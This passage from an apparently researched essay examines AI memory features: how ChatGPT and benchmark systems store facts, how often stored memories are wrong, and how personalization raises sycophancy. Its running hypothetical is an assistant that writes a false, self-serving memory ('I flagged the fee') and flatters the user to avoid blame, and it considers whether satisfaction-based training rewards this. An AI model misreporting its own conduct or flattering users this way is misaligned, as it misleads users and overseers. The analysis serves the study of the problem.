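In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT saves facts, using chat histories that 80 users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. During a conversation, the model can send a sentence to a tool called "bio", which stores it for later conversations. Users can ask for this, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the model can also save useful details without being asked. Only 4% of 2,050 entries followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share among 7,051 updates.

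OpenAI's policy is for the model to keep preferences, recurring tasks and similar facts, and to leave out trivial or short-lived ones. A booking chat of 40 messages might be stored as a single line. In Dash and colleagues' data, 52% of entries contained psychological information, such as what the user wanted, believed or knew. The entry imagined earlier, "user knew about the fee and preferred the cheaper fare", makes claims about the traveller's knowledge and wishes that she never typed.

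When a new conversation starts, the product can put all its stored notes into the model's instructions or search them for relevant ones. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that help the same user repeatedly, does both. Its agents start each session with the full memory, and a language model also picks out the relevant parts at every turn.

Products use the word "memory" for several methods, which differ in how much of Monday's conversation the agent can still see.

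| Method | What the agent has in view later | Where the original messages are |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Single sentences, mostly about the user | In the user's chat history |
| Session summaries | A short account of one or more conversations | In the user's chat history |
| Search over past chats | The old messages that best match the request | Partly in the agent's view |
| Shortening a long conversation | A summary of the early part, plus recent messages | Further up the same thread, if the product keeps them |

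The agent works from saved facts and session summaries instead of the transcript, while the traveller can still open the original. Shortening the current conversation can be more confusing, because the traveller and the agent seem to be looking at the same thread. The traveller can scroll up to the messages about fares, but the agent has only a summary of them.

Search can't reliably show that something was never said, even though it looks safer because it returns the actual words. In the travel example, the important fact is that a warning is missing. A search for "cancellation fee" might return ten messages about fares, and the agent would have to guess whether a warning appeared in the rest. To be sure, it would have to read the whole conversation.

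ChatGPT users can review, edit and delete saved entries, but users of other products may not see the text the model works from. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a four-month trial in which 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion called Luke. After every session, a model wrote a one-sentence summary of the day and a 100-word summary of the month, which users could read before the next session. Luke worked from a third summary, so users who found no mistakes in the two they could read couldn't conclude that Luke's was accurate.

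The model updated Luke's summary from the previous summary and the latest session, without rereading older transcripts. A mistake could therefore persist from one version to the next. If each update had a 3% chance of corrupting a particular fact, and nothing restored it, the fact would have a 26% chance of being wrong after ten updates.

### How a wrong entry can affect a rating

Suppose Monday's entry falsely says "user accepted the cancellation fee to get the cheaper fare". On Thursday the traveller asks what they decided, and the assistant tells her that she accepted the fee. This is an ordinary false recap, and it can change what she remembers in the ways described earlier. Instructing the assistant to be honest wouldn't help much, since nothing it can see contradicts the entry.

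The user may also let the claim pass without believing it. When Luke brought up something from an earlier session, users continued with that topic in only 19 of 64 cases. Their silence is little evidence of whether they agreed, but a memory system might treat it as confirmation.

The assistant can also act on the entry without repeating it. A month later, the traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon. The assistant books another fare with a cancellation fee and writes, "Booked, with the kind of fare you prefer." She may infer that she once agreed to such fares and blame herself if she has to cancel. A checker looking for false statements about Monday's conversation could easily miss this message because it doesn't mention that conversation.

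But if the assistant acts on a wrong entry and books a kind of fare she never wanted, the booking may cost her money and she may rate the assistant lower. Delayed ratings should therefore discourage entries that lead to bad decisions more than entries that only change who gets blamed for past bad decisions.

In ChatGPT, the model writes memory entries as messages to the memory tool, so a developer could train on those messages like any other output. As with recaps, training would favour self-serving entries only if it rewarded them based on the later rating.

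### How often stored memories are wrong

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems on invented dialogues between an assistant and simulated users whose jobs, health, friends and tastes changed over the years. The shorter version of the test has 20 users, each with about 160,000 tokens of dialogue. GPT-4o compared what each system stored with a list of facts it should have stored.

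The researchers also deliberately included cases in which the assistant mentions something untrue about the user's life and the user neither confirms nor corrects it. A good system should not store the false detail.

| System | Listed facts stored | Planted false details stored | Changed facts updated correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
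| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 21.9% |

MemOS stored more true facts than the other systems, but it also stored more than half of the planted false ones. In the longer version, where irrelevant dialogue brought each user's history to a million tokens, it stored 71% of the false facts. Memobase stored fewer false facts, mainly because it stored so little overall.

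Most of the inaccuracy was in notes that didn't match any listed fact. In the shorter version, notes that matched one scored between 86% and 92% for accuracy, depending on the system, while all notes together scored between 32% and 62%. The remaining notes must therefore have scored no more than 15%. So a memory system that writes fewer notes might be more accurate, though it would also forget more.

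The planted details matter most for the hypothesis because they show how a false recap could become a stored fact. If the assistant writes "I flagged the fee" on Thursday and the traveller replies with a question about seats, the system may save the claim and use it in later recaps. But the planted details were about users' lives, and a system designed to store facts about the user might ignore a claim about the assistant's conduct.

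Real conversations may produce fewer errors than these tests. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of ChatGPT's memory entries were directly grounded in the user's context. Some of the other 16% may have been reasonable inferences rather than errors. But checking an entry against what the user wrote doesn't show whether the assistant gave a warning.

Giving a model the full transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate account either. Sumida and colleagues collected 72 moments when users referred to an earlier conversation, then had GPT-4.1-mini generate new replies with every earlier message in its context.

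| Reply | Cases out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Generic, with no use of the earlier conversation | 28 |
| Recalled only the gist | 19 |
| Invented details | 17 |
| Used the earlier details fully | 6 |
| Admitted not remembering | 2 |

With the same context, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts behind these moments, so it could find the information but often didn't use it in conversation. Having it list the relevant details before replying was not enough. In 37 of the 48 cases where it listed the right details, it still left them out of the reply. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and newer ones do better. Given only a summary, GPT-5.5 showed it remembered the topic in 53.4% of cases, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

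### Whether the errors favour the agent

None of these studies sorted errors by whether they made the agent look better or worse. Most of the facts in HaluMem couldn't have revealed a bias in the agent's favor, because an agent gains nothing by getting, for example, the name of a user's friend wrong.

The diary replies offer a little more evidence. GPT-4.1-mini invented details, which can make an assistant seem attentive, far more often than it said it had forgotten. But its most common failure was a bland reply that made no claim about the past. Luke also made errors that made it look bad. When one user asked about an earlier discussion of Brittany, Luke told her they hadn't talked about Brittany yet.

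The format of saved facts could favour the agent even if the errors are random. A system that records the user's wishes will tend to describe a booking as her choice and leave out what the agent failed to tell her. It also leaves out the agent's help, such as noticing that her passport was about to expire. The net effect probably depends on the case, with the agent benefiting most when the user later wonders who was to blame. This bias would exist before any training on delayed ratings.

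### How stored context changes a model's replies

Even accurate notes can make a model more inclined to please the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State University studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

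Each model answered in three conditions: without any context, with a student's real conversations, and with a condensed profile that a model had extracted from those conversations. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
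| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that context increased agreeableness in four of the five models. The condensed profile had the greatest effect, which appeared in three models. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made some models more agreeable, including Llama 4 Scout by 15 points, so the content of the context can't fully explain the increase. In a separate test on political topics, two models reflected users' views more closely only when they had inferred those views accurately.

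These effects come from context. Jain and colleagues didn't train the models between conditions, so the experiment can't show that reward training had shaped the profiles. It also doesn't show that the profiles were inaccurate. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may work differently from those in the experiment.

The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user. *Tailored to you*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, offers some support for this. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In the memory group, the chatbot received a cumulative summary of past sessions, rebuilt at the end of each day. On the first day it had no summary, only instructions on how to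 personalise, but participants in this group were already less willing to take its advice than those in the control group. The researchers suggest that the instructions may be a reason for this.

Like its perceived usefulness, participants' closeness to the chatbot and their opinion of its competence grew with repeated use, whether or not it remembered them. In exploratory analyses, the memory group differed from the control group in two ways that may matter for recaps. People in the memory group disclosed more personal details as the days passed, and in a final task they accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible (p = .027), but not when they were impossible. A false recap is usually plausible, so a chatbot's memory might make users slightly more likely to believe it. But the researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons,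 and they don't report what participants remembered of earlier sessions.

Agreeableness could make a false recap more or less likely. A model that avoids telling users they are wrong may be less likely to write "you took a risk and lost". But it might readily write "you made a sensible trade-off between price and flexibility", which flatters the traveller and hides the assistant's failure to mention the fee. To show that training caused such a message, researchers would have to give the model the same stored notes before and after training, because a growing profile could produce the change by itself.

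### What developers train summarisers to do

Mehri and colleagues trained models to write better notes without using satisfaction as the reward. After each session, the model writes a "reflection" on the user's preferences, such as a wish for short answers or for several options before a decision. The reward is:

R(r, ε) = R_coverage(r, ε) + R_format(r)

Here r is the reflection and ε is the set of messages in which the user insisted on a preference. A judge model scores the reflection on how fully it covers those preferences and whether it invents any. The second term rewards the reflection for following the required structure.

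Agents with better notes helped users more. Adding memory without extra training lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's average success across five kinds of problem from 36.2% to 35.2%, but training on reflections raised it to 39.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's success rose from 34.0% to 35.5% with memory and to 36.8% after training. These tests used simulated users, but 19 people also tried agents with and without memory over three sessions. Their satisfaction rose with the memory agent, though Mehri and colleagues did not train on those ratings.

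In this setup, the judge has the user's original words, so inventing a preference should lower the model's reward. But the reference set contains only messages in which the user insisted on a preference. If a reflection added "the agent warned her about the fee", nothing in the set would confirm or refute it. A travel company that adopted the method would also have to check its notes against what the assistant said and what it left out.

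Other developers reward memories for being useful. Mehri and colleagues cite several systems that learn from whether an agent correctly answers questions about past interactions. The final reward for Cursor's Composer has a similar effect, since it also covers the summaries the agent writes for itself. If the agent writes in a summary that a test passed when it failed, it may build on broken code and lose the reward.

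The diary trial suggests that rewarding agents for user satisfaction instead would do little to make their memories accurate. Sumida and colleagues randomly varied how much history Luke could use. Accuracy on standard memory tests ranged from 19.7% with only a summary to 70.1% with the full history, yet average satisfaction hardly changed. Every version had at least a summary, so users may still care whether Luke has any memory at all.

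Users seemed to care whether Luke showed that it remembered earlier conversations. When they referred to one and the reply showed memory of the topic, they rated the session 0.56 standard deviations higher than when it didn't. This is only a correlation, from 48 sessions with 16 users. No one tested whether a convincing made-up memory would have pleased users as much as an accurate one. If so, training on satisfaction could favour confident recall whether or not it was accurate.

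The same false note, "I flagged the fee and she accepted it", would fare differently under each reward.

| What earns the reward | Likely effect on the false note |
|---|---|
| Covering the user's stated preferences, as in Mehri and colleagues' training | No gain, and a loss if the judge treats it as an invention |
| Correct answers about past conversations | A loss if a question asks about the fee, otherwise little effect |
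| Success in a later task | A loss if the note leads to a worse booking, otherwise little effect |
| The user's satisfaction | A gain if she believes it and blames the assistant less |

Mixing these rewards might not remove the problem. A note about who was responsible for an old fee may never affect another booking or come up in a test question, in which case only the satisfaction reward would depend on its content. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the note-writing step for accuracy alone.
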